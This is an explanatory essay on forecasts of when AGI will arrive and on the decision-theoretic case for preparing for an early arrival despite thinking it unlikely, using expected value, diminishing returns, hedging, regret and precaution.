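# Short and long AGI timelines: why prepare for an early arrival one thinks unlikely

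## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and what counts as early or late

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and nobody knows when they will succeed. Forecasts by people who have studied the question run from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. (A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems already qualify, though the forecasters discussed here set the bar higher.)

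The arrival date of AGI matters a great deal to people who work on the risks of advanced AI. The main risk is AI takeover, in which humans lose control over the future to misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend. A researcher who expects AGI in two years will choose different projects from one who expects it in twenty. The expected date may also affect whether a student goes straight to work or stays for a doctorate, and whether a foundation spends its money now or saves most of it. Many of these people prepare for AGI to arrive in the next few years even though they think it probably won't. Whether they are right to do so depends on how probable each arrival date is, what work can achieve if AGI arrives then, what can wait, and what they lose if it doesn't.

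In AI forecasting, a person's *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AI crosses some stated threshold. An *early arrival* means AGI within a few years, and a *late arrival* means AGI after a decade or more. Someone with "short timelines" assigns a high probability to an early arrival, and someone with "long timelines" to a late one.

### Mode, median and interval

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a leading proponent of short timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast to show how little a single date conveys. The forecast was for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The mode, or single most probable year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as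 not, was 2030. The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, leaving a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

The numbers differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so the early probability is concentrated in a few years while the rest is spread over decades (the "long right tail"). The AI Futures Project added, in reply to a reader, that computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly later on, which spreads the late probability over still more years. As a result, a forecaster who learns that AGI is further off than expected may become less sure of the date.

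Ord also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for any later term. The next term is the most likely, but planning only for that term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

Much of the public misread *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, as giving the team's median forecast. Scott Alexander, a member of the team, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing. Alexander said they kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. The others had later medians, and Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

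### The current spread

Forecasters also use different thresholds for AGI, so a date means little unless the threshold is stated. Ord forecasts *transformative AI*, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that point because work on the transition mostly has to take effect before then. The definition is vague, and its two conditions could be met years apart, but a more precise one (say, AI that can do 99% of remote jobs) would leave a planner to guess how reaching that threshold relates to the deadline for the work.

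*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts for two narrower milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists roughly when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a threshold close to the one in Kokotajlo's March forecast.

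In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, runs separate questions on "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system.

| Forecaster | When | Threshold | Forecast |
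|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by about September 2028, 50% by about March 2031 |
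| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord, for Forethought | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2050, given arrival before 2100 |

Only the AI Futures forecasts came after a report that moved many people's estimates in November 2026. The report was by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which had spent eleven weeks studying how far Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was using AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since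 October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still controlled the process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

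Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. In August, even the model used by Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line put the Superhuman AI Researcher before the end of 2027. Extending the speed-ups that employees report for their own work gave mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

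These dates should be discounted somewhat. They assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The chance of arrival in 2027 must be lower once possible slowdowns are included. The group's estimates also move a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) barely changed their dates in August, before the shift in November. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings this large are a reason not to rely too heavily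 on the latest date.

Others who read the METR report changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the benchmark trends, citing data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than those trends suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the trends predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR studied only Anthropic, so both may be right about the companies they studied.

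Greenblatt's figures may well be out of date. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Ord's median was still 2038 when he spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July, though he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

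### What "long" used to mean

Not long ago, a median forecast of 2038 would have counted as short. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, writes that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and argued that preparations could take that long. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come in the next 30 years and thought it was too early to prepare. In 2016 one writer took 8,500 words to defend a probability of more than 10% that it would arrive by 2036. By 2025, Toner found, both industry leaders and traditional sceptics had moved to forecasts of three to twenty years.

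Some people hold views at each end of that range. Amodei said in February 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. On Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Forecasts have not fully converged, since the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast, which uses a stricter threshold, falls a little beyond Toner's range. Still, a "late" arrival in the current debate usually falls within the working life of someone now starting a career.

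Despite this convergence, people disagree about what happens next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI very soon but any transformation of the real world only much later. They disagree with more worried people about *takeoff speed*, which classically means the time from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans). Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and the like, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

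People who give the same date for AGI can still disagree about what will follow. Some expect AI that fully automates AI research to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, and soon afterwards to invent in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. Others also expect AI to improve AI, but think the feedback loop will be complete only once machines can also make chips and build data centres, so the world will take some years to become unrecognisable. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will make research modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

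Some of the gap comes from how people define AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder sort of "AGI" in mind, and starting from a weaker system makes the time to superintelligence look longer. The rest of the gap is substantive. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. He reasons that AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years in many domains, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He weighs this against shortages of computing power and the possible limits of current methods, which might slow progress only after AGI. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligence trained in a data centre might start out like a brilliant new graduate, with no experience of any particular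 workplace. He guessed that it could take six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job.

### Why Ord thinks timelines should be broad

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people still disagree, even though they have all updated on the evidence. To hold a narrow range of years, a person must be almost sure that those who disagree don't understand the question better, but among equals the other side does about half the time. People who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

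His other reason is that the experts' own distributions are already wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a good deal. (Ord wrote in March that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later since 2023 and Erdil's earlier.) All the leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project widened his forecast in August 2026 because he thought his model's results were overconfident. The model gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these figures to 60% and 80%.

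The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks. Forecasters disagree partly about what counts as AGI, as the four-year gap between Metaculus's two questions suggests, and some may have better records than others. If Anyone Builds It, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, points out that superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Greenblatt says that deferring to other experts does not move him much towards later dates.

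Broad forecasts can also differ on the chance of an early arrival, which is the number that matters most here. Ord's interval implies about a 10% chance by early 2029. Kokotajlo's March forecast, which was just as lopsided and nearly as uncertain about how late AGI might arrive, gave a 27% chance by 2028.

### How unlikely is "unlikely"

A rough way to combine conflicting forecasts into one probability is to average them. Suppose someone equally trusts three forecasters, who put the chance of AGI within three years at 50%, 15% and 1%. The average is 22%, which is well below even odds but much too large to round down to zero. Leaving out the 50% forecast would require real confidence that it is wrong.

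Most people who prepare for an early arrival while calling it unlikely give it a chance of roughly 10 to 30%. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He compares this to a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year, which a mayor could not responsibly ignore. Arguments about one-in-a-million chances raise separate difficulties. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast no longer thinks an early arrival unlikely, and so needs no special reason to prepare for it.

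## The expected-value case for preparing for an unlikely early arrival

The usual argument for preparing for an early arrival of AGI, even if one gives it only a 20% chance, is that a plan's value depends on its *leverage* as well as on probability. Leverage is how much good a unit of work or money does if AGI arrives at a given time. If work achieves several times as much when AGI comes early, preparing for an early arrival can do more good on average than preparing for a late one.

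To work this out, a planner takes each possible arrival date and multiplies their *credence* in it (the probability they assign to it) by the plan's leverage if AGI arrives then. Adding up the results gives the plan's expected value:

*expected value = sum over arrival dates of (credence in the date × leverage at that date)*

Suppose a funder thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, a 50% chance of arriving in the ten years after that, and a 30% chance of arriving later. She can fund either emergency procedures that AI companies could adopt at once or a new research institute. The procedures would do 10 units of good if AGI came within five years, 1 unit if it came in the following ten, and none if it came later. The institute would do 0, 4 and 1 units of good in the same three periods. The procedures have an expected value of 2.5 (0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) and the institute 2.3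 (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1). The procedures are therefore the slightly better choice, even though AGI is most likely to arrive in the middle period, when the institute would do four times as much good. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.

The same expected-value calculation can favour slow projects. In his Forethought essay, Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book still has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. Ord used to think there wasn't time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

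This kind of reasoning has already directed a good deal of money. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains some of the thinking behind the foundation Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's focus areas without the 10% estimate, but that the estimate was important for ranking it so high.

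### How likely an early arrival has to be

With only two scenarios, the sum reduces to a simple threshold. Let *p* be the credence in an early arrival, so that the credence in a late one is 1 − *p*. Early-aimed work is work that people choose because it pays off if AGI arrives early, and late-aimed work is the counterpart for a late arrival. Suppose a unit of early-aimed work is worth *k* times as much in its own scenario as a unit of late-aimed work is in its own. The expected values are then *p* × *k* and 1 − *p*, and early-aimed work wins when

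*p > 1 / (1 + k)*

If the two kinds of work are equally valuable in their own scenarios, *k* is 1 and early arrival has to be more likely than not. The threshold falls to 25% when *k* is 3, to 20% when *k* is 4 and to 9% when *k* is 10. So a person with a 20% credence should choose early-aimed work if they think it has more than four times the leverage. (The rule assumes that each kind of work is useless in the other scenario. That is seldom quite true, and the threshold shifts when some of the value carries over.)

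Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about *k*. It may be high because few people will have time to work on an early arrival, or low because a later arrival gives projects time to grow. It also depends on how much good it does to prevent a disaster. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be if humans avoided AI takeover. Taylor thought it would be worth 29% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, and MacAskill thought 54% more, largely because they consider an early arrival more likely to leave a handful of people in control of everything. Someone would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 29–54% more in the 2027 scenario to have the same leverage as in the 2035 one. If they also thought the 2035 scenario was four times as likely, the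 reduction would have to be about five to six times as large as in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so the percentages deserve little trust, but anyone estimating *k* still has to count the value of what they save as well as the chance of saving it.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt made an early attempt to quantify the whole comparison. He divided AI safety work into work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years and work for a world where it arrives in 20 to 70 years, and collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimate was that the earlier arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, a credence of about 18%. They thought present work was 1.5 times as relevant when aimed at the earlier scenario, because that scenario's needs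 are easier to foresee. They also expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total, which would make an extra unit of work on it worth a tenth as much. Multiplying 1.5 by 10 gives a *k* of 15 and a threshold of only 6%. Work aimed at the earlier scenario came out about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

That calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so someone who adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, so *k* drops to 3 and the threshold rises to 25%. An 18% credence is then too low, and late-aimed work is about 1.5 times as valuable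 as early-aimed work.

Cotton-Barratt chose the two assumptions to err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. He concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, though he leaned towards more early-aimed work. His inputs were rough. The five guesses about the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and he noted that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's might reverse the answer. The exercise is weak evidence that early-aimed work was better in 2015, and much stronger evidence that the low probability of early arrival isn't enough to settle the question.

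### Dividing effort when returns diminish

The threshold suits a person choosing a single project better than it suits a foundation or a whole research field. If everyone followed it when *k* is 3, they would all drop late-aimed work as soon as their credence rose from 24% to 26%. But *k* changes as people switch to early-aimed work, because the first researchers to work on a problem take the most promising approaches and later ones add less.

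A common way to model this is to assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of effort does the same amount of good. The value of one more unit of effort is then inversely proportional to the effort already there. Let *A* stand for the stakes if AGI arrives early (the good that a given percentage increase in effort would do) and *B* for the stakes if it arrives late. If a share *s* of all effort goes to early arrival, one more unit there is worth *pA/s*, and one more unit on late arrival is worth (1 − *p*)*B*/(1 − *s*). If one of these is larger, the field can gain by moving effort towards it, so at the best split they must be equal. Solving for *s* gives

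*best share for early arrival = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)*

With a 20% credence and equal stakes, the best share of effort for early arrival is 20%. If the stakes are three times as high in the early scenario, it is 43%. The all-or-nothing rule would give early arrival no effort in either case, since 20% is below the thresholds of 50% and 25%. The table gives other illustrative cases, with the all-or-nothing answer in brackets.

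| Credence in early arrival | Equal stakes (A = B) | A = 3B | A = 10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% (nothing) | 25% (nothing) | 53% (everything) |
| 20% | 20% (nothing) | 43% (nothing) | 71% (everything) |
| 30% | 30% (nothing) | 56% (everything) | 81% (everything) |

People whose probabilities for early arrival differ by a factor of three can agree that the field needs both kinds of work. If the stakes are three times as high under early arrival, someone who gives it a 10% chance wants a quarter of all effort to go to preparing for it, and someone who gives it a 30% chance wants a little over half.

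These shares depend on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. In a separate piece on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt argues that this is roughly true in any area with many unrelated problems, because people solve the easiest and most useful ones first. For example, the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while resources for drug research grew exponentially. But he expects the pattern to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. He cites a count of leading researchers that fitted a logarithmic curve in mature fields and a square-root curve in new ones, though he isn't sure that such counts measure progress well.

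AI safety is a fairly new field, so the square-root curve may suit it better. Returns diminish more slowly on this curve than on the logarithmic one, so the best split is closer to the all-or-nothing answer. At a 20% credence, early arrival should get 36% of the effort if its stakes are three times as high, not far below the 43% under logarithmic returns. If the stakes are equal, it should get only 6%, compared with 20% under logarithmic returns.

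Returns can diminish even more slowly. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, doubling spending lowers the value of the next dollar by only 23%, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. The best share for early-aimed work would then be 32% if the stakes are three times as high and 2% if they are equal. A substantial early-aimed effort therefore makes sense on all three curves in the first case, but in the second the case for it depends almost entirely on the logarithmic assumption.

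### What the next person should do

Few people decide how a whole field divides its effort between preparing for early and late AGI. Most choose only where to put their own effort, so the best division matters to them mainly in comparison with the actual one.

When the credence in early arrival is 20% and the stakes are three to one, the best share of effort for early arrival is 43%. If 60% of the field's effort already goes to early arrival, one more unit of effort is worth 0.2 × 3 ÷ 0.6 = 1 there and 0.8 × 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2 on late arrival. The next person therefore does about twice as much good by working on late arrival, even though early arrival deserves a far larger share of effort than its probability. If only 20% of the effort went to early arrival, the next person would do three times as much good working on early arrival as on late arrival.

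This agrees with the threshold once *k* includes the effect of other people's work. At the best split, with 43% of effort on early arrival, an extra unit of early-aimed work is worth four times as much if AGI arrives early as an extra unit of late-aimed work is worth if it arrives late. The threshold is then exactly 20%, so someone with a 20% credence in early arrival could reasonably work on either scenario. With 60% of effort on early arrival, *k* falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%.

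Two people with the same forecast can therefore rightly make different choices if they disagree about what everyone else is doing. Even if most effort should go to preparing for late arrival, a person deciding whether to work on it still needs to know whether the field has too little of that work now.

The answer can reverse once we count future work, because a late arrival would give other people years to do more late-aimed work. Suppose the field now does 60 units of early-aimed work and 40 of late-aimed work, but would bring the late-aimed total to 200 before a late arrival. An extra unit of late-aimed work would then be worth 0.8 ÷ 200, or 0.004, while an extra unit of early-aimed work would still be worth 0.6 ÷ 60, or 0.01. Since the early-aimed unit is worth two and a half times as much, the next person should choose early arrival. Today's headcount is a fair guide only for late-aimed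 work that has to start now, such as work that takes decades to mature.

### Hedging and betting

A *hedge* is effort spent on a scenario to limit the harm if it occurs, without betting that it will. Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would warrant, because the world will be least prepared for it. In the example above, giving 43% of effort to an event with a 20% chance is a hedge. Giving it nearly all the effort would be a bet, because the field would have accomplished little in the 80% of cases where AGI comes late. But a single researcher can work only on early arrival without making that bet, if enough colleagues work on something else.

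Ord's volcano, with its 20% chance of erupting next year, illustrates the difference well because planners for real volcanoes have worked out when to act. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) advise officials to protect people when the probability of an eruption exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. For Vesuvius, they put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 a person and the value of saving a life at €800,000. They assumed that evacuation would save the life of one evacuee in ten, since a flow of hot gas and ash would reach only part of the area. The expected benefit per evacuee if the volcano erupts is therefore €80,000, and the threshold is 10%. A scientist would call a 10% chance low confidence, but on these figures it is enough to evacuate everyone. Cheaper steps, such as putting the emergency services on high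 alert or commandeering public transport, can be justified at lower probabilities.

In Ord's example, the mayor faces a 20% chance of an eruption spread over a whole year. On the Vesuvius figures, keeping everyone away for a year would cost four times as much as a three-month evacuation, so the threshold for evacuating would rise to 40%. The mayor shouldn't bet on an eruption by emptying the town for the year, but should certainly hedge against one by lining up transport and watching the mountain.

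The comparison with a volcano fails when it comes to warning signs. A mayor can postpone the evacuation in the hope that the volcano will give some notice. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. If he is right, people preparing for AGI have to do more of the expensive work in advance than the mayor does.

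Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He expects that many ministers, on hearing that experts disagree, will feel free to believe whichever date suits them, and he warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve. He offers no figures, but there is some support for his view. In January 2026, Taylor and MacAskill expected that if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, this would happen before any major US government investment in AI safety research and without binding international agreements on AI. When a government does almost nothing about an early arrival, a little more effort should do a lot of good. In the running example, if early arrival gets only 2% of the effort, an extra unit there does 37 times as much good as an extra unit on late arrival. With square-root returns, it still does about five times as much.

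### Whether specialists already do too much

By contrast, Ord thinks that people who already work on the risks of AI hedge strongly against an early arrival, and may even be betting on one. He bases this on seeing many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected the reverse, that the field was doing too little to prepare for early scenarios. The two views are compatible, since the field may have changed a lot in eleven years. Cotton-Barratt also counted any arrival before about 2035 as early, which includes much of what Ord would now call the middle of his range.

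Michael Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, had already given reasons to doubt that specialists are well prepared for an early arrival. He was discussing problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably had the goals their makers intended, such as misuse, permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Researchers usually respond to these problems by writing a research agenda and finding people to work through it. Dickens expects this approach to make no meaningful progress in the next ten years, since philosophers have made very little progress on comparable questions in 300 years. There are also several such problems, and failing at any one of them could be catastrophic. He thinks few researchers ask what they should do if timelines are short, and he would like more of them to.

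In reply to Ord, Dickens agreed that timelines should be broad but denied that specialists hedge well. He argued that much of their research only makes sense if AGI is a long way off, and that the field puts too much effort into alignment (giving AI systems the intended goals) and too little into delaying AGI. The sooner AGI arrives, the less likely anyone is to have solved alignment in time.

A reader of Dickens's essay objected that if people can solve these problems, human-level AI should be able to solve them too, so research might speed up just when it is needed. Dickens had partly anticipated this. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, and so to become superintelligent before it has answered the philosophical questions. This is plausible, but it applies mainly to the most philosophical problems on his list and is a weaker reason to give up on the more practical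 ones, such as preventing misuse.

Ord and Dickens partly measure different things. Ord considers how much effort people aim at an early arrival, and Dickens considers how much of the field's work would succeed if one happened. Only useful effort should count towards the split. If half of the work aimed at early arrival in the 60% example would achieve nothing, the field has 30 useful units on early arrival and 40 on late arrival. The early share of useful work is then 43%, which matches the best split rather than exceeding it.

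Neither of them has measured the field's work, so both are relying on informed impressions. Dickens's argument supports changing what people do about an early arrival more than it supports adding people. It is also weaker for someone who shares Ord's forecast that AGI is more likely than not over ten years away, because that person can still expect slow research to finish in time in most cases.

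## Small probabilities, regret and distrust of forecasts

Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff can seem to justify almost anything. The best-known example is *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI takeover. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits.

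The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But the expected deaths from refusing are still enormous unless the chance that he is telling the truth is small enough to offset the number of lives at stake. The stranger can also name a far bigger number in a few more words, without making his story proportionally less likely. Someone who always maximises expected value therefore has to pay. Yudkowsky thought paying was plainly wrong, but couldn't satisfactorily explain why. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

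### Whether a 20% chance is a Pascal's mugging

A 10–20% chance of an early arrival is far higher than the chance that the mugger is honest. Marzocchi and Woo would evacuate the area around Vesuvius at 10%. The payoff doesn't have to be astronomical either. At a credence of 20%, early-aimed work needs only a little over four times the leverage of late-aimed work to be the better choice. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people were dismissing arguments as Pascal's wagers because the payoff was large, without checking that the probability was small.

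The chance that one person's work changes the outcome is much smaller. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and 10,000 people preparing for that scenario would together cut the risk of AI takeover in it from 30% to 25%. Together they would have a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.05) of preventing a takeover, an average of one in a million per person.

Even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an AI takeover is not a case of Pascal's mugging. If takeover killed everyone alive today, that chance would save 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. If 10,000 people with the same chance all declined to help because each was so unlikely to matter, together they would give up a 1% chance of saving eight billion lives. Few people regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging, although its odds are longer. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a single vote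 had on average about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election.

The small chance that one person's work will make a difference is no reason to favor preparing for a late arrival of AGI, because someone doing that is also one of thousands. It matters more to someone choosing between AI risk and a cause with well-measured results, such as distributing bed nets against malaria.

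The more serious difficulty is that such small effects are hard to observe, so people may not know whether they are helping. Research that makes AI systems easier to control might also make them easier to sell, which would bring AGI closer. If someone's work had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing one, nine tenths of its apparent value would disappear. Anyone relying on a tiny chance of success needs good reasons to think that the chance of doing harm is even smaller.

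Some arguments about AI resemble Pascal's wager. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticise people who consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, preventing extinction should always be everyone's top priority. A person can check for this mistake by dividing their probability of early AGI by a hundred and seeing whether their plan changes. It should change for someone who thinks early-aimed work has ten times the leverage, because the threshold for favouring that work is 9%. If they would keep the same plan at any probability, Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies.

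### Rules that leave out probability

Some decision rules avoid this problem by not using probabilities. Under *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, a planner works out how well each plan would do in each scenario. A plan's *regret* in a scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best plan for that scenario. The planner then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

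Suppose work aimed at an early arrival of AGI does 3 units of good if AGI arrives early, work aimed at a late arrival does 1 unit if it arrives late, and neither does any good otherwise.

| Plan | Good done if early | Good done if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-aimed work | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Late-aimed work | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Under this rule, the planner should therefore choose early-aimed work even if she thinks an early arrival has only a 1% chance, because the rule doesn't use her credence. At 1%, early-aimed work has an expected value of 0.03 and late-aimed work 0.99, so she would give up 97% of the expected good. Early-aimed work has the higher expected value only if the chance of an early arrival is above 25%.

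Anyone who follows minimax regret also has to pay the mugger, because paying risks losing only five dollars, while refusing risks all those deaths. They can avoid this only by excluding scenarios that aren't credible, which requires deciding how improbable a scenario has to be before they ignore it. So minimax regret is a poor argument for work aimed at an early arrival, even though it often leads to the same choice as expected value.

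Ord criticised decisions based on regret in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, though he was talking about a feeling more than a formal rule. He imagined spending three and a half years on a book, only for transformative AI to arrive during typesetting. He thinks the fear of feeling like a "chump" steers people away from long projects that are worth the risk, and says no textbook on rationality recommends deciding this way. Wiblin added that even a 50% cut in a project's expected value is small compared with the differences between projects.

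Textbooks do discuss minimax regret, but the rule would usually support Ord's side. Suppose a book would do 10 units of good if there is time for it to have an effect and none otherwise, while a quick project would do 1 unit either way. The author's largest possible regret is 1 unit if she writes the book and 9 if she does the quick project. Expected value also favours the book, by 8 to 1, if she gives an early arrival a 20% chance. People who give up on a book for fear of wasting their time overlook the regret they might feel if AGI came late.

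*Precautionary principles* put more weight on avoiding serious harm. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a mild version, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. This supports some preparation for an early arrival, but a planner must still weigh probabilities to decide how much is cost-effective. A stronger version requires avoiding the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. If the worst outcome is an early arrival for which nobody has prepared, then under this version all effort should go to preparing for one, whether its chance is 50% or 1%.

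Strong precaution is also hard to apply when every option could end badly. A late arrival might also lead to AI takeover if nobody had done the slow work it allows time for. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem for governments in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect that restricting powerful AI to a few companies as a precaution would leave many products dependent on the same models, so that one flaw or leak could do widespread damage.

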